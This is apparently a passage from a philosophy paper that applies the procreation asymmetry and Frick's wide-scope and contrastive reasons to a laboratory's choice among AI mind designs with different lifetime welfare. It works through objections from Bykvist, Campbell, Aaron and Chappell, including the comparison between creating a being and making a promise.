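In their paper for the Institute for Futures Studies, Bykvist and Campbell accept that the derivation about Bad works but argue that the same reasoning proves too much. A mind of another design might have a lifetime welfare of exactly zero. Its life would be neutral and so fall short of being worth living. The laboratory couldn't make *w* true, and Rule 2 would yield a reason not to build the mind. Yet if all else is equal, nothing seems to count against creating a neutral life.

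We can fix this by replacing "at least worth living" with "at least neutral", so that a welfare level of zero meets the threshold. The verdicts on Bad, Modest and Rich stay the same. But the rules don't determine where the threshold should be. If we had set it at 50, Rule 2 would have produced a reason against building Modest.

### The missing conclusion about Rich

Bykvist and Campbell also raise a more serious objection. According to the second half of the asymmetry, there is no reason to create a being just because its life would be good. The derivation for Rich shows only that the Threshold Requirement and the two rules don't entail such a reason, which leaves open the possibility that there is one.

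A totalist could accept the whole derivation, including both rules and the claim that we have a reason to make it true that any being we create has a life at least worth living. She could still add, without contradicting herself, that we also have a reason to create happy beings. So Frick seems to be mistaken in claiming that the Threshold Requirement is enough by itself to generate both halves of the asymmetry.

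He can't fix it by saying the Threshold Requirement is the only welfare-based reason that applies to creating people, because he accepts others, such as a reason to give a particular child a very happy life instead of a moderately happy one. He could more cautiously say that every such reason is either wide-scope or merely contrastive, meaning that it is a reason to choose one way of creating someone rather than another. This would rule out the totalist's extra reason, but only by assuming almost exactly the second half of the asymmetry.

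### The delightful dilemma

Even the claim that the laboratory has no reason to build Rich is in some doubt on Frick's theory. On that theory, the laboratory has a reason to make it true that, if it builds Rich, Rich has a life worth living. The laboratory complies with this reason by building Rich, and also by building nothing. The reason must be strong, since it is supposed to explain the strong reason against creating miserable beings. Bykvist and Campbell call this a "delightful dilemma", because the laboratory will do something it has strong reason to do whichever option it picks. But people who hold the asymmetry think there is no positive reason to build Rich.

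Frick could answer that the asymmetry only denies a reason to create someone *because* their life would be good, and that the reason the laboratory complies with here isn't based on the Rich mind's welfare. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the Threshold Requirement doesn't specify what its reason is based on, so if we can't assume that it is based on welfare in the case of Rich, we can't assume it in the case of Bad either. Then we haven't shown that Bad's misery is what counts against building it.

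The dilemma makes little difference to the choice. Rich and None satisfy the reason equally, so it can't favour one over the other, and building Rich remains optional. But the theory was supposed to explain this by showing that a reason is absent, and it instead implies a reason that both options satisfy.

Bykvist and Campbell suggest a repair on Frick's behalf. The Threshold Requirement could become a contrastive reason:

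- I have a moral reason to make it true, rather than false, that if I create a being, its life is at least neutral.

A contrastive reason applies only when both sides of the contrast are available. If the laboratory must choose between Rich and None, it cannot make the conditional false, so the principle doesn't apply and the dilemma disappears. If it must choose between Bad and None, it could make the conditional false by building Bad, so the principle still counts against Bad. When all three are available, the principle supports both Rich and None over Bad, but not Rich over None.

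Greenspan's own theory has a similar restriction. According to DeCew, it says an agent can have an obligation to bring about something only if that thing is neither unalterably true nor unalterably false. When the options are Rich and None, the conditional is unalterably true because the laboratory can't make it false. If the same restriction holds for reasons, the laboratory has no wide-scope reason in this choice, and the delightful dilemma doesn't arise.

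Neither repair shows that there is no reason to choose Rich, because a principle that doesn't apply to the choice between Rich and None can't entail this.

### Aaron's mirror principle

The gap would matter less if conditional reasons naturally ran in only one direction. Aaron argues that they don't. He writes down a negative counterpart of Frick's principle:

- We have a reason to make it *false* that, if we create a person, we do not make that person happy.

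An "if … then" statement of this kind is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. So the only way to comply with a requirement to make it false that, if you create someone, you don't make them happy is to create someone and make them happy. Aaron compares this to a rule to make it false that, if you develop your talents, you don't use them for the greater good. The wording sounds roundabout, but to follow the rule you have to develop your talents and use them for the greater good.

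In symbols, the mirror principle for an AI mind is R(¬(*b* → ¬*w*)), which is equivalent to R(*b* and *w*). Here is how the laboratory's options compare under the two principles:

| Option | Complies with the Threshold Requirement | Complies with the mirror principle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Bad | No | No |
| Modest | Yes | Yes |
| Rich | Yes | Yes |

Someone who accepted both principles would have a reason against building Bad and a reason to build Modest or Rich, much as a totalist does.

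Aaron uses the mirror principle against a possible defence of Frick. If we can act for someone's sake only if that person exists, it is unclear how we could avoid creating a miserable person for that person's sake. The defence is that we might appeal to a wide-scope reason to make it true that, if we create someone, we make them happy for their sake. The "if" clause assumes that the person exists, so there is someone for whose sake we can act. We derive the reason not to create a miserable person from this wide-scope reason, so perhaps it is also for that person's sake.

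But if that works, we can say the same about the mirror principle, and there is also a reason to create happy people for their sake. Aaron doubts that it works. When we use Rule 2 to go from "if we create someone, we make them happy for their sake" to "we do not create them", we drop the whole second part, including the words "for their sake".

Aaron was asking for evidence besides the intuition, so he does not accept the asymmetry's intuitiveness as grounds for rejecting the mirror principle. Another reply is that the mirror principle is really an unconditional reason to create happy people, written as a conditional. That seems correct, but we can rewrite the wide-scope Threshold Requirement in the same way, as R(¬(*b* and ¬*w*)), an unconditional reason not to create a being without giving it a life worth living. Without the conditionals, we are left with a reason to avoid creating beings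 with bad lives and no matching reason to create beings with good ones.

### Does the logic explain the asymmetry?

Frick uses a single wide-scope principle to derive both a reason to look after a mind once it exists and a reason not to create one that nobody could help. The second reason applies before any mind is created, whether or not the laboratory goes on to create one. These are advantages over the narrow-scope version and over actualism. Bykvist and Campbell think that Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones, but they deny that the wide-scope principle helps to explain the asymmetry satisfactorily.

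One reason for doubt is that the rules work equally well with absurd premises. Suppose we had a reason to make it true that, if we create a being, its life is *not* worth living. The laboratory can't give the Rich mind such a life, so Rule 2 would yield a reason not to build Rich, and there would be no corresponding reason against building Bad. This reverses the asymmetry, yet the derivation is just as valid. Frick's version is better because of the content of the Threshold Requirement, which we have to defend on other grounds.

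It is also unclear whether the Threshold Requirement explains the verdict that the laboratory has a reason not to build Bad, or the verdict explains the requirement. DeCew points out that, in standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation), an obligation not to do *p* entails an obligation to make it true that, if *p*, then *q*, for any *q*. If I ought not to lie, then I ought to make it true that, if I lie, I blow up the universe. She takes this as a sign that such formulas don't capture what we mean by conditional obligations. If reasons follow the same rule, the verdict entails the requirement as applied to Bad, and we can derive each from the other.

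The requirement, when stated in plain English, may also appeal to us partly because we take it to mean something else. Frick's derivation needs a material conditional, the logician's "if … then", which is true whenever its first part is false, so building nothing counts as compliance. Aaron observes that our ordinary judgments don't clearly support this reading. We agree that people have a reason to keep their promises if they make them, but we may think they have this reason only once they have made a promise. Similarly, on an everyday reading, "if the laboratory built Bad, that mind would have a life worth living" is false even if the laboratory builds nothing. If the requirement were a reason to make *that* sentence true, building nothing wouldn't comply with it, and the derivation would fail.

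Frick can therefore use the logic to state the reason against Bad without assuming that Bad will exist, but he cannot use it to argue against the mirror principle. For that he has to return to the argument from mattering, which is disputed.

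## Standards met to different degrees and the better-off design

The Threshold Requirement permits the laboratory to build Modest even when it could build Rich, because both minds would have lives worth living. To explain why Rich is the better choice, Frick argues that we can meet a normative standard more or less well.

### Ground, scope and satisfaction

A normative standard, in Frick's sense, is a criterion for judging the outcomes an agent can bring about. Its ground is whatever gives it normative force, and its scope is the set of outcomes in which that ground exists at some time. An outcome within the scope either satisfies the standard or fails it. The agent has a standard-regarding reason to avoid outcomes that fail the standard, but no such reason to avoid those that satisfy it or lie outside its scope.

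Frick illustrates this with someone considering climbing Mount Everest. She will need a working oxygen mask at that altitude, but not if she stays in the lowlands. Her need is the ground of the standard, and its scope covers only the outcomes in which she climbs. Lacking a working mask is a reason not to attempt the climb, but having one is no reason to climb. These reasons are prudential, meaning they concern her own interests, so the pattern isn't limited to morality.

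When we create a person, the ground of the standard is the new person, who has moral status, and the outcome satisfies the standard if that person's life is at least worth living. Frick writes about children, but the same structure applies to an AI mind with moral status. If the laboratory builds Rich, a standard for that mind's welfare applies, and the outcome satisfies it. If the laboratory chooses None, no such standard applies.

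Frick's example of a climber's oxygen mask does little to support the claim that we have no reason to create happy beings. The mask meets a need that only the climb creates and leaves the climber breathing no better than she would at home, which is enough to explain why owning it is no reason to climb. A good life seems to be more than relief from needs that come with existing, so a totalist can accept everything Frick says about the mask. The example is more useful when the climber has two masks to choose from.

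### One mind that could have either life

Suppose the climber can take either a rudimentary oxygen mask like Edmund Hillary's in 1953 or a state-of-the-art model. Both are good enough. If she had only the old mask, she would have no prudential reason against climbing. Since she has both, she has a reason to take the modern one, which meets her need better, but having it gives her no reason to climb.

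Frick thinks most standards admit of degrees in this way, and proposes the Principle of Greater Satisfaction:

- If I am to bring about one of two outcomes that satisfy (or fail) the same standard to different degrees, I have a standard-regarding reason to choose the outcome that satisfies it to the higher degree.

Two standards count as the same only if they are of the same kind and the same individual grounds them. The principle therefore covers a single being whose life could go in different ways. For creation, it implies the Maximization Requirement:

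- If I can create an individual with a life worth living at welfare level *W*, or create the same individual with a life worth living at a lower level *V*, I have a contrastive reason to choose *W* rather than *V*, if I am to create that individual at all.

Frick uses this to explain why the pregnant woman should choose the procedure that would make her child happier.

A similar case for the laboratory requires dropping the assumption that different designs yield different individuals. Suppose the engineers have one design with a setting that they must choose before they start the mind. The low setting would give the mind a lifetime welfare of 40 and the high setting 90, and the same mind would exist either way. By the Maximization Requirement, the engineers have a reason to choose the high setting rather than the low one. Choosing the low one would be worse for the mind they create.

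The engineers' reason is merely contrastive. Given that they will start the mind, they have a reason to start it at 90 rather than 40. The philosopher Justin Snedegar holds that all reasons for action are reasons to do one thing rather than another, but Frick relies only on the weaker point that a reason to do *p* rather than *q* need not be a reason to do *p*. The requirement doesn't apply to a choice between starting the mind at 90 and never starting it, so it doesn't conflict with the procreation asymmetry.

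### Two different minds

The Principle of Greater Satisfaction doesn't apply to Modest and Rich, since the two minds would be different individuals and would ground different standards. Frick therefore adds the Principle of Standard Selection:

- Suppose I can bring about either an outcome to which standard *X* applies or an outcome to which standard *Y* applies. If *X* and *Y* are of the same kind, the second outcome satisfies *Y* to a higher degree than the first satisfies *X*, and all else is equal, then I have a contrastive reason to bring about the second outcome rather than the first.

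The version for creation is the Selection Requirement:

- If I can create one individual with a life worth living at welfare level *W*, or a different individual with a life worth living at a lower level *V*, I have a contrastive reason to create the first rather than the second, if I am to create a new individual at all.

With these principles, we can finally derive the preference for Rich:

1. If the laboratory builds Modest, the standard of the Modest mind's welfare applies, and a life at 40 satisfies it.
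2. If the laboratory builds Rich, the standard of the Rich mind's welfare applies, and a life at 90 satisfies it.
3. Both are standards of welfare, so they are of the same kind.
4. A life at 90 satisfies its standard to a higher degree than a life at 40 satisfies its own.
5. So the laboratory has a contrastive reason to build Rich rather than Modest, if it is to build either.

The conclusion doesn't depend on Modest being bad or worse for anyone, so the Selection Requirement is not a narrow person-affecting principle. (Whether the laboratory owes it to any particular mind to build Rich is a separate question.)

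Frick contrasts choosing which mind to create with choosing between benefits to people who exist anyway. Suppose the laboratory can give either a small benefit to one running mind or a large benefit to another. It has a reason to give the larger benefit rather than the smaller, but it also has an unconditional reason to give each of them. If it could help only the first mind, it would still have a reason to do so. Frick accepts that there is a reason to create Rich rather than Modest, but not that there is an unconditional reason to create either.

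In the second chapter of his dissertation, Frick combines the Maximization and Selection Requirements into one claim, which holds whether or not the two possible lives belong to the same individual. This is useful for software minds, whose identity may be especially hard to determine. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instantiation of the original. It is presumably no easier to tell how much engineers could change a design before it would produce someone else. On Frick's combined claim, engineers have a reason to choose a life at 90 over one at 40 even if they can't tell whether the two designs would produce the same individual.

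Both requirements, as Frick words them, cover only lives worth living. Suppose the laboratory will build either Bad, at −20, or another design that would produce a mind at −50. The Threshold Requirement gives it a reason against building each, but does not rank them. Frick would presumably want a reason to prefer Bad, since he thinks creating J is a lesser evil than creating K, who would suffer for longer. This seems easy to repair, because the Principle of Greater Satisfaction already covers degrees of failure, and we could extend the Principle of Standard Selection in the same way.

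### Can one satisfied claim be more satisfied than another?

Frick's 2020 article also applies the Principle of Standard Selection to hiring, to show that the principle has support apart from giving the right answer about creating people. Suppose an employer can hire one of two workers for the same money. Both would receive adequate pay, but one lives in a country with a high income tax and would keep only a small fraction of it. Frick thinks the employer should hire the worker who would keep more, even if hiring either would do the same amount of good overall. Yet the fact that the pay would be adequate is no reason to hire anyone.

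Aaron suspects that we share this verdict mainly because we dislike greedy governments, or because we care more about an identifiable employee than about the anonymous people who benefit from the taxes. His own version involves two freelance graphic designers in different countries. After tax, one would keep $4,000 and the other $5,000, and both amounts are clearly adequate. Each would buy the same computer with the money, but it costs $2,000 in the first country and $3,000 in the second because of an import tax. Other prices are the same in both countries. In Aaron's experience, people judge that it doesn't matter which designer you hire.

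If the $5,000 payment is more adequate, it is a counterexample to Frick's principle. Frick could deny that a clearly satisfied claim can be any more satisfied, but then he could no longer say that Rich satisfies its standard to a higher degree than Modest. He could instead say that this limit applies only to claims to pay. That would save the principle but leave it without the support he wanted from the hiring case.

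Another possible reply is that the adequacy of pay depends on what the worker can buy with it. Each designer could buy the computer and have $2,000 left over, so their pay would be equally adequate and Frick's principle wouldn't favour either of them. But Frick would still need a case in which one worker's pay is more adequate although hiring either does equal good overall. His original case fits if the taxes benefit other people as much as they cost the worker. Aaron thinks the preference disappears there too, once we imagine that the government spends the taxes well.

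The example of the two masks doesn't help support the Principle of Standard Selection, because a totalist can explain the climber's reason to take the modern mask by the greater good it does her. Both masks also meet the same climber's need, so the example is at most evidence for the Principle of Greater Satisfaction. Frick's principles show how someone could consistently prefer Rich to Modest without thinking there is a reason to build either. But the main evidence for the Principle of Standard Selection seems to be our judgments about whom to create.

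### Weaker reasons and the lack of a best design

Both requirements give only pro tanto reasons. Outside the running example, Rich might be riskier than Modest or cost far more to run, and either could outweigh the reason to prefer Rich.

Frick also allows these reasons to weaken as welfare rises. He says the Maximization Requirement is compatible with the prioritarian intuition that benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off. The reason to make a child extremely happy rather than very happy may be weaker than the reason to make it very happy rather than moderately happy, even if the difference in welfare is the same. Other considerations outweigh a weaker reason more easily, and a parent who ignores it does a lesser wrong. Nothing in the Selection Requirement seems to rule out the same treatment.

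Frick gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose the reason to choose a life at *W* over one at *V* has a strength of √*W* − √*V*. The reason to choose a life at 90 over one at 40 then has a strength of about 3.2. The reason to choose a life at 1,090 over one at 1,040 has a strength of only about 0.8, although both pairs differ by 50.

Frick thinks we always have some reason, however weak it becomes, to make our offspring even better off if we can. We can never completely satisfy the standard of someone's welfare, as we can completely keep a promise, because for any happy life we can imagine a happier one.

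This means there may be no best design. If the laboratory has a finite list of designs, one of them will have the highest welfare, or several will tie. But suppose that, for every design, the engineers could produce a better one at no extra cost. Then whatever they built, there would be another design that they had a contrastive reason to build instead. It doesn't help that the reasons become weaker, since even a very weak reason favours the better design if nothing counts against it. (Whether the engineers would therefore act wrongly whatever they built depends on how contrastive reasons bear on wrongness.)

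Parents rarely have to worry about this, but makers of software might have much more room for improvement. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, so one could live through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. They also suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating can gain it as much. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and could perhaps create pleasures as intense as the worst torments.

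In practice, improvements use limited resources. Running a mind faster, for example, takes more hardware, and each further increase in speed takes more resources than the last as speeds approach the limits of technology. If the reason for each improvement also gets weaker, at some point it will probably no longer justify the resources required. The lack of a best design is therefore mainly a problem for an idealised laboratory where improvements are unlimited and require no resources.

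### Minds with different capacities for welfare

Step 4 of the derivation relies on the assumption that more welfare means a higher degree of satisfaction. This assumption is questionable because some minds might be capable of much more welfare than others.

Suppose one possible system is small and can never have a lifetime welfare above 40, but will reach that level. A larger system could in principle reach 200, but will have only 90. We could measure how well each life satisfies its standard by the amount of welfare in it, which is an absolute measure. Or we could use a proportional measure and divide the welfare by the highest level that the mind could reach. The worm in this table has made-up numbers:

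| Mind | Welfare (absolute measure) | Highest possible welfare | Share reached (proportional measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small system | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Larger system | 90 | 200 | 45% |
| Contented worm | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The absolute measure gives the laboratory a reason to build the larger system rather than the small one, while the proportional measure gives it a reason to do the opposite. The measures conflict only when we compare different individuals. If one mind with a ceiling of 200 could have a life at 40 or at 90, both measures favour 90, since 45% is more than 20%. The conflict therefore affects the Selection Requirement but not the Maximization Requirement.

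Chappell raises this problem with two possible people, B and C. B would have a severe congenital condition and a good life. If anyone with different genes would be a different person, B could not have existed without the condition, and B's life may be the best B could have. C would have a much better life than B, but one that fell short of C's own best. On a proportional reading of Frick's view, we would have more reason to create B than C. Chappell adds that if we extend the principle beyond people, we might have to prefer worms at 100% of their meagre capacity to people at 99% of theirs.

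Designers of digital minds could produce such cases very easily. Shulman and Bostrom describe a range of possible minds, from insect-like or even thermostat-like ones to superintelligent ones with more computing throughput than today's entire human population. They also imagine a mind whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that there be at least fourteen stars or that someone press a certain red button at least once. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a mind that wants only the button pressed reaches its maximum welfare once someone presses it. A laboratory using the proportional measure would have a reason to build this mind rather than a much happier one with a few unfulfilled wishes. Some theories of welfare would exclude such preferences as unreasonable, but that wouldn't resolve the case of the worm.

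A laboratory could also improve its score by removing capacities. Suppose it replaces the larger system with a design that produces a mind with a ceiling of 90 and the same welfare of 90. The proportional score rises from 45% to 100%, although the new mind is no better off than the old one would have been. If unused capacities would have frustrated the larger system, its welfare of 90 already reflects that frustration. It is hard to see any other reason to prefer the new design.

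Still, the proportional measure reflects a distinction we do make between an individual's level of well-being and how well it is doing by the relevant standard. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive disability, misfortune, and justice*, calls the second "fortune" and argues that a life can be good relative to the range of well-being that the individual's native psychological capacities make possible. A dog has a fairly low level of well-being, he points out, but it may be flourishing, while a normal human adult at the same level would be very badly off.

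McMahan thinks most people measure fortune against the capacities normal for an individual's species. It is unclear what would replace species for a machine. We might compare a system with others built on the same architecture, or with every system its maker sells, and a life at welfare level 40 could count as flourishing in one group and as a misfortune in the other. We could avoid this by looking only at the system's own capacities, but these may not be fixed. If its welfare grows with subjective time, faster hardware could raise the maximum welfare it can reach without any change to its design.

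McMahan's question also differs from the laboratory's. He asks whether existing individuals have a special claim to compensation because they are badly off. We can agree that a contented dog has no such claim without thinking that its contentment is a reason to create it instead of a slightly less contented person.

Frick chooses the absolute measure. He holds that if we create a person, we have reason to want their life to go as well as possible "in an absolute sense". If a congenital illness makes a life mediocre, though still worth living, we have reason to regret this for the person's sake, even if their life could not in practice have gone better. We should therefore create C rather than B, and the laboratory should build the larger system rather than the small one.

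This gives the right answers but raises a problem. If there is reason to regret B's mediocre life for B's own sake, there would seem to be reason to regret the small system's life too, although it went as well as that system's life could. Chappell says that a happy chicken's life lacks the richness of a human life, but that there is certainly no reason to regret this for the chicken's sake. He agrees that we have more reason to want a human to exist than a chicken, but he thinks this is because we have a strong reason to want the human to exist and a much weaker one to want the chicken to exist. Frick can't say this, because he denies that we have either reason.

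An absolute measure also requires a unit of welfare that applies to very different minds. Shulman and Bostrom explain why this is difficult if welfare depends on the strength of preferences. In the standard mathematical treatment, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether one agent wants something more strongly than another does. Some methods avoid this problem by giving every agent's preferences equal weight, but a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a psychologically complex mind, which is close to the problem with worms.

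Shulman and Bostrom doubt that small and large minds would be equal in pleasure even if each felt the most intense pleasure possible, which could be one that takes up all of a mind's attention. They think a larger mind that is "more conscious" could contain a greater amount of maximally intense pleasure.

Chappell suggests that Frick might do best to apply his principle only where the same scale naturally fits both lives. That could cover two versions of one architecture with similar capacities. But the Selection Requirement would then not apply to the choice between the small and larger systems, and makers of digital minds may often face such choices. The restriction would also make the preference for Rich over Modest depend on whether the two minds had similar capacities. The running example specifies only that one life is at 90 and the other at 40, so anyone who thinks this is enough to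 favour Rich is already using an absolute measure.

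## The comparison with making a promise

The fact that I would break a promise is a reason not to make it, but the fact that I would keep it is no reason to make it. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry think that creating someone works the same way: a being's misery would be a reason not to create it, but its happiness would be no reason to create it. If they are right, the asymmetry is less strange than it looks, because we already accept a similar one about promises.

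### From Narveson to Frick

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) used the comparison to defend utilitarians against the charge that they must have as many happy children as possible. He replied that duties depend on the existence of people, and that no plausible morality requires us to go out of our way to create duties for ourselves. We ought to keep our promises, but it doesn't follow that we ought to make as many as we can.

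He also pointed out that a duty to relieve suffering has the form of a general rule that if anyone is suffering, we should help them. We comply with the rule if nobody is suffering or if we help those who are, and we break it only by leaving an actual sufferer without help. A couple therefore don't break such a rule by declining to have a happy child, but they do if they have a child knowing that its misery is unavoidable. This is close to Frick's later idea of a wide-scope reason.

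If we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child who would foreseeably fall short, and nearly every child would. Narveson took this as a strong argument against such a duty. Frick avoids the problem by setting the threshold at a life worth living and treating any reason to aim higher as contrastive.

Frick describes a promise as an act that "creates" a promisee, someone with a right to have the promisor do what they promised. If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, a normative standard applies to what I do, which I satisfy if I walk the dog and fail if I stay at home. If I promise nothing, there is no promisee and the standard doesn't apply. For the laboratory, building Rich would be like making a promise that it will keep, building Bad like making one that it can't keep, and building nothing like making no promise.

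Others had used promises in population ethics before Frick. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, discusses Gregory Kavka's argument that we shouldn't add people to the population if we would then do less well by those who already exist, just as someone who has made one promise and can keep only one shouldn't make another. But Kavka also thought that extra happy people have value. McMahan objected that the analogy then fails, because there seems to be no comparable reason to make extra promises. Aaron's criticism of Frick relies on a similar mismatch.

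### Promises kept in part

Frick also wants the comparison to support the preference for Rich over Modest, which requires that promises can be kept more or less well. He imagines promising to pick someone up at the station at noon. On what he calls a "rigorist" view, only complete performance keeps the promise, although some failures are worse than others. On a "permissive" view, arriving slightly late can still keep the promise, but arriving on time keeps it better. Only the permissive view matches the laboratory's choice, since Modest's life at 40 already satisfies the standard.

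Now suppose I can promise a lift to either Ann or Ben. I would be a few minutes late for Ann, though within the permitted delay, and exactly on time for Ben. By Frick's reasoning, I have a contrastive reason to promise Ben rather than Ann, but no promissory reason to promise either of them. The two judgments about AI minds follow the same pattern.

The extension matters because earlier defenders of the asymmetry offered little support for preferring the happier life. Narveson's later theory let parents decide whether to have a child, provided that they had the happier child if they had a choice. McMahan objected that the rest of the theory didn't support this condition, since parents who ignored it would make nobody worse off than that person might have been. Aaron asks whether Frick's analogies support the preference in a way that isn't ad hoc, meaning that they do more than restate it.

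Frick's hiring case was supposed to provide such support. He specifies that hiring either worker would do equal good, because otherwise the preference would have a simpler explanation. Existing people already have claims to our help, and the money would help one of them more. But Aaron's case of the two graphic designers suggests that the preference disappears when the good done is equal. He thinks the same holds for larger sums, and a totalist can explain this indifference without a further principle.

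Aaron says that his criticism also applies to promises, though he doesn't work through a case. We can construct one by supposing that Ann will stop to buy coffee when her train arrives, so she won't have to wait for me even if I am five minutes late. A lift would help her exactly as much as it would help Ben. I then seem to have little reason to promise the lift to Ben rather than to Ann.

Someone who still prefers Ben may feel that even harmless lateness is a small breach of my promise to Ann. On this rigorist view, I would be failing Ann slightly. But a reason to avoid failing people can't explain the preference for Rich, because building Modest doesn't fail the standard at all. Partly kept promises therefore give the Selection Requirement little independent support.

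### The value of a kept promise

Aaron's other test is whether an analogy gives us evidence, apart from the intuition itself, that reasons to create are asymmetrical. The analogy with promising might seem to pass this test. If we should promote whatever is good, and keeping promises is good, then we should apparently make promises constantly. Since that is absurd, we might conclude that we shouldn't always respond to what is good by promoting it, and that we need not promote happy lives by creating them.

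Aaron replies that making and keeping a promise usually has no value of its own to promote. Suppose you are going to bring your friend some cookies. She gets the same cookies whether or not you promise to bring them, and in many circumstances the promise adds nothing good. But making and breaking a promise may disappoint her and damage her trust. Even if it did neither, it might still be bad in itself, or a general practice of making promises one won't keep might still have bad effects. So we can explain the asymmetry about promises by saying that broken ones are bad and kept ones are neutral.

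We can't explain the procreation asymmetry in this way, because a happy life is good for the one who lives it, as Frick accepts. Promising to bring cookies that you were going to bring anyway gives nobody anything extra, but if the laboratory builds Rich, there will be a mind with an excellent life.

This also answers one of Narveson's arguments. He imagined a universe in which everyone is perfectly happy through their own efforts, so nobody has a moral reason to do anything for anyone else. He thought that people who favour increasing the population for moral reasons would have to rank this universe below one containing sufferers whom others could help. But that follows only if they want more duties to fulfil. A totalist wants more happiness, so has no reason to prefer a universe with more sufferers or more promises to keep.

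Some promises do add something good. If your friend is having a terrible morning and only a promise to visit would cheer her up, Aaron agrees that you have a reason to make the promise. Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises — or none at all*, argues that this kind of reasoning causes trouble for utilitarians who think we must always do what is best. On their most plausible account, promises contribute to well-being by giving people assurance. So we are obliged to make a promise whenever keeping it would maximise overall well-being, which could mean making a great many promises. Aaron only needs the weaker claim that there is some reason to make a promise when it would do some good, and this seems right.

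He gives similar explanations for several other asymmetries, including one about creating desires that he adapts from the philosopher Jacob Nebel:

| Act | A reason against it | Apparently no reason for it | What the good version adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a promise | You would break it | You would keep it | Usually nothing |
| Making someone who can't scratch her own nose want you to scratch it | You wouldn't scratch it | You would scratch it | Nothing better than leaving her without the desire |
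| Setting students an extra exam | The questions would be unfair | The questions would be fair | Nothing by itself |
| Making an extra statement | It would be dishonest | It would be honest | Nothing by itself |
| Creating a life | It would be miserable | It would be happy, according to the asymmetry | A life that is good for someone |

The example about desires is the most interesting, because a satisfied desire sounds like something good. Aaron compares creating a desire with getting a child to want to learn a musical instrument. If learning to play would be good for the child, and the child would otherwise do something of no value, you have a reason to create the desire. So whether creating and satisfying a desire is worthwhile seems to depend on the desire.

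Frick's comparison with justice has a further problem. On a view like John Rawls's, principles of justice apply among people who take part in a cooperative practice. Participants have reason to treat one another justly rather than unjustly, but an outsider has no justice-related reason to join. Nor, as Aaron points out, is there a reason to extend the lives of people in a just society merely so that they can go on treating one another justly. But there plainly is a reason to give existing people more happy years. Frick has to explain why this reason disappears when the happy years would belong to someone new. The comparison can't help him explain this, because in the case of justice there is no corresponding reason even for existing people.

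One could reply that a happy life is good for the one who lives it but doesn't make the world better overall. Happy lives would then be more like kept promises. Aaron objects that this is just another version of the asymmetry and needs evidence as much as the original does. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to explain a related asymmetry for the individual, in which existing with a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing, although existing with a happy life isn't better. But Nebel's explanation starts from the badness of early death, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that promises are evidence for the asymmetry.

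Frick may not need the analogies to be evidence for the asymmetry. He says he isn't offering a knock-down argument against people who think there are reasons to create happy lives, and Aaron acknowledges that the analogies could be read as supporting a weaker claim. Promises at least show that reasons can be asymmetrical without being inconsistent. That helps someone who worries that the asymmetry makes no sense, but it won't persuade a totalist who understands the asymmetry and thinks it false.

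### Are created minds all downside?

Chappell thinks the comparison is offensive as well as unhelpful. At best, you keep a promise, which leaves things morally no better than if you had never made it. If people are like promises, he argues, then they have no value in themselves, and creating them can make things morally worse but never better. Someone who respects people's value should want them to have good lives, not just to avoid bad ones, which we could do equally well by having no people at all. If AI minds matter in the same way, his complaint applies to them too.

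Frick could reply that Chappell compares the created being to the wrong part of the analogy. In Frick's version, the being corresponds to the promisee, not to the promise, and having no reason to make our friends extra promises doesn't make us think less of them. On this reading, what lacks value in advance is the satisfaction of a claim that nobody yet has.

He can also point out that his theory requires more than avoiding bad lives, since the standard of someone's welfare has no upper limit. A laboratory that had built Rich would therefore still have reason to care about that mind once its life was worth living. The argument from mattering also does not rule out being glad that the Rich mind exists, since it would then be there to be glad for.

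These replies make the view sound much less cold, but they don't remove the disagreement. Frick still has to deny that the prospect of a life we would be glad about is a reason to create it. Chappell objects that this leaves no reason to favour a happy mind over no mind.

In the third chapter of his dissertation, Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival, appealing to humanity's final value, the value it has for its own sake. This helps him answer the charge that he must be indifferent between humanity and a barren planet. One could extend the idea to AI minds and say that it is valuable for beings of this kind to exist at all. But even if that gave a laboratory a reason to build the first such mind, the reason wouldn't come from how good the mind's life would be for it. The reason might also no longer apply once enough of these minds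 existed. Chappell wants each individual's good life to count in favour of creating that individual, and the value of a kind doesn't give us that.

### How far an AI mind resembles a promisee

Narveson, Frick and Aaron discuss the analogy for human children. Several differences become important when we apply it to AI minds, though some of them also arise with children.

The most basic difference is that a promisee normally exists before anyone makes the promise. If I decide not to promise my friend anything, she still exists, and her life can go well or badly. So the argument from mattering can't explain why I have no reason to make the promise, because it relies on there being nobody to miss out. The better explanation is that my friend would gain nothing. In Rich, by contrast, there would be a great deal of good for the mind, and Frick's explanation is that nobody misses out on it if the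 laboratory builds nothing. Frick can say that in both cases nobody has the relevant claim. But my friend lacks a claim because I haven't given her one, while the Rich mind would lack one because it doesn't exist, and these seem to be different explanations.

A promisee can also usually refuse a promise. If Ann doesn't want a lift, she can say so, and I won't be bound to give her one. A mind that doesn't exist yet can't refuse to be created or ask for better terms. This removes a safeguard, though it doesn't weaken the reason against building Bad. So a laboratory that is unsure whether a design would have a life worth living should probably be more cautious than someone making an ordinary promise.

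Someone who has been made a promise can later release the person who made it. Once an AI mind is running, it might likewise be able to give up some of its claims, for example by telling the laboratory not to spend any more on improving its life. It could hardly give up the standard of its own welfare, because a life at −20 would still be bad even if the mind forgave its makers. It also matters how a release is obtained. If I hypnotised you into releasing me from a promise, I would presumably still be bound by it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory couldn't escape its responsibilities by designing a mind that would always give up its claims.

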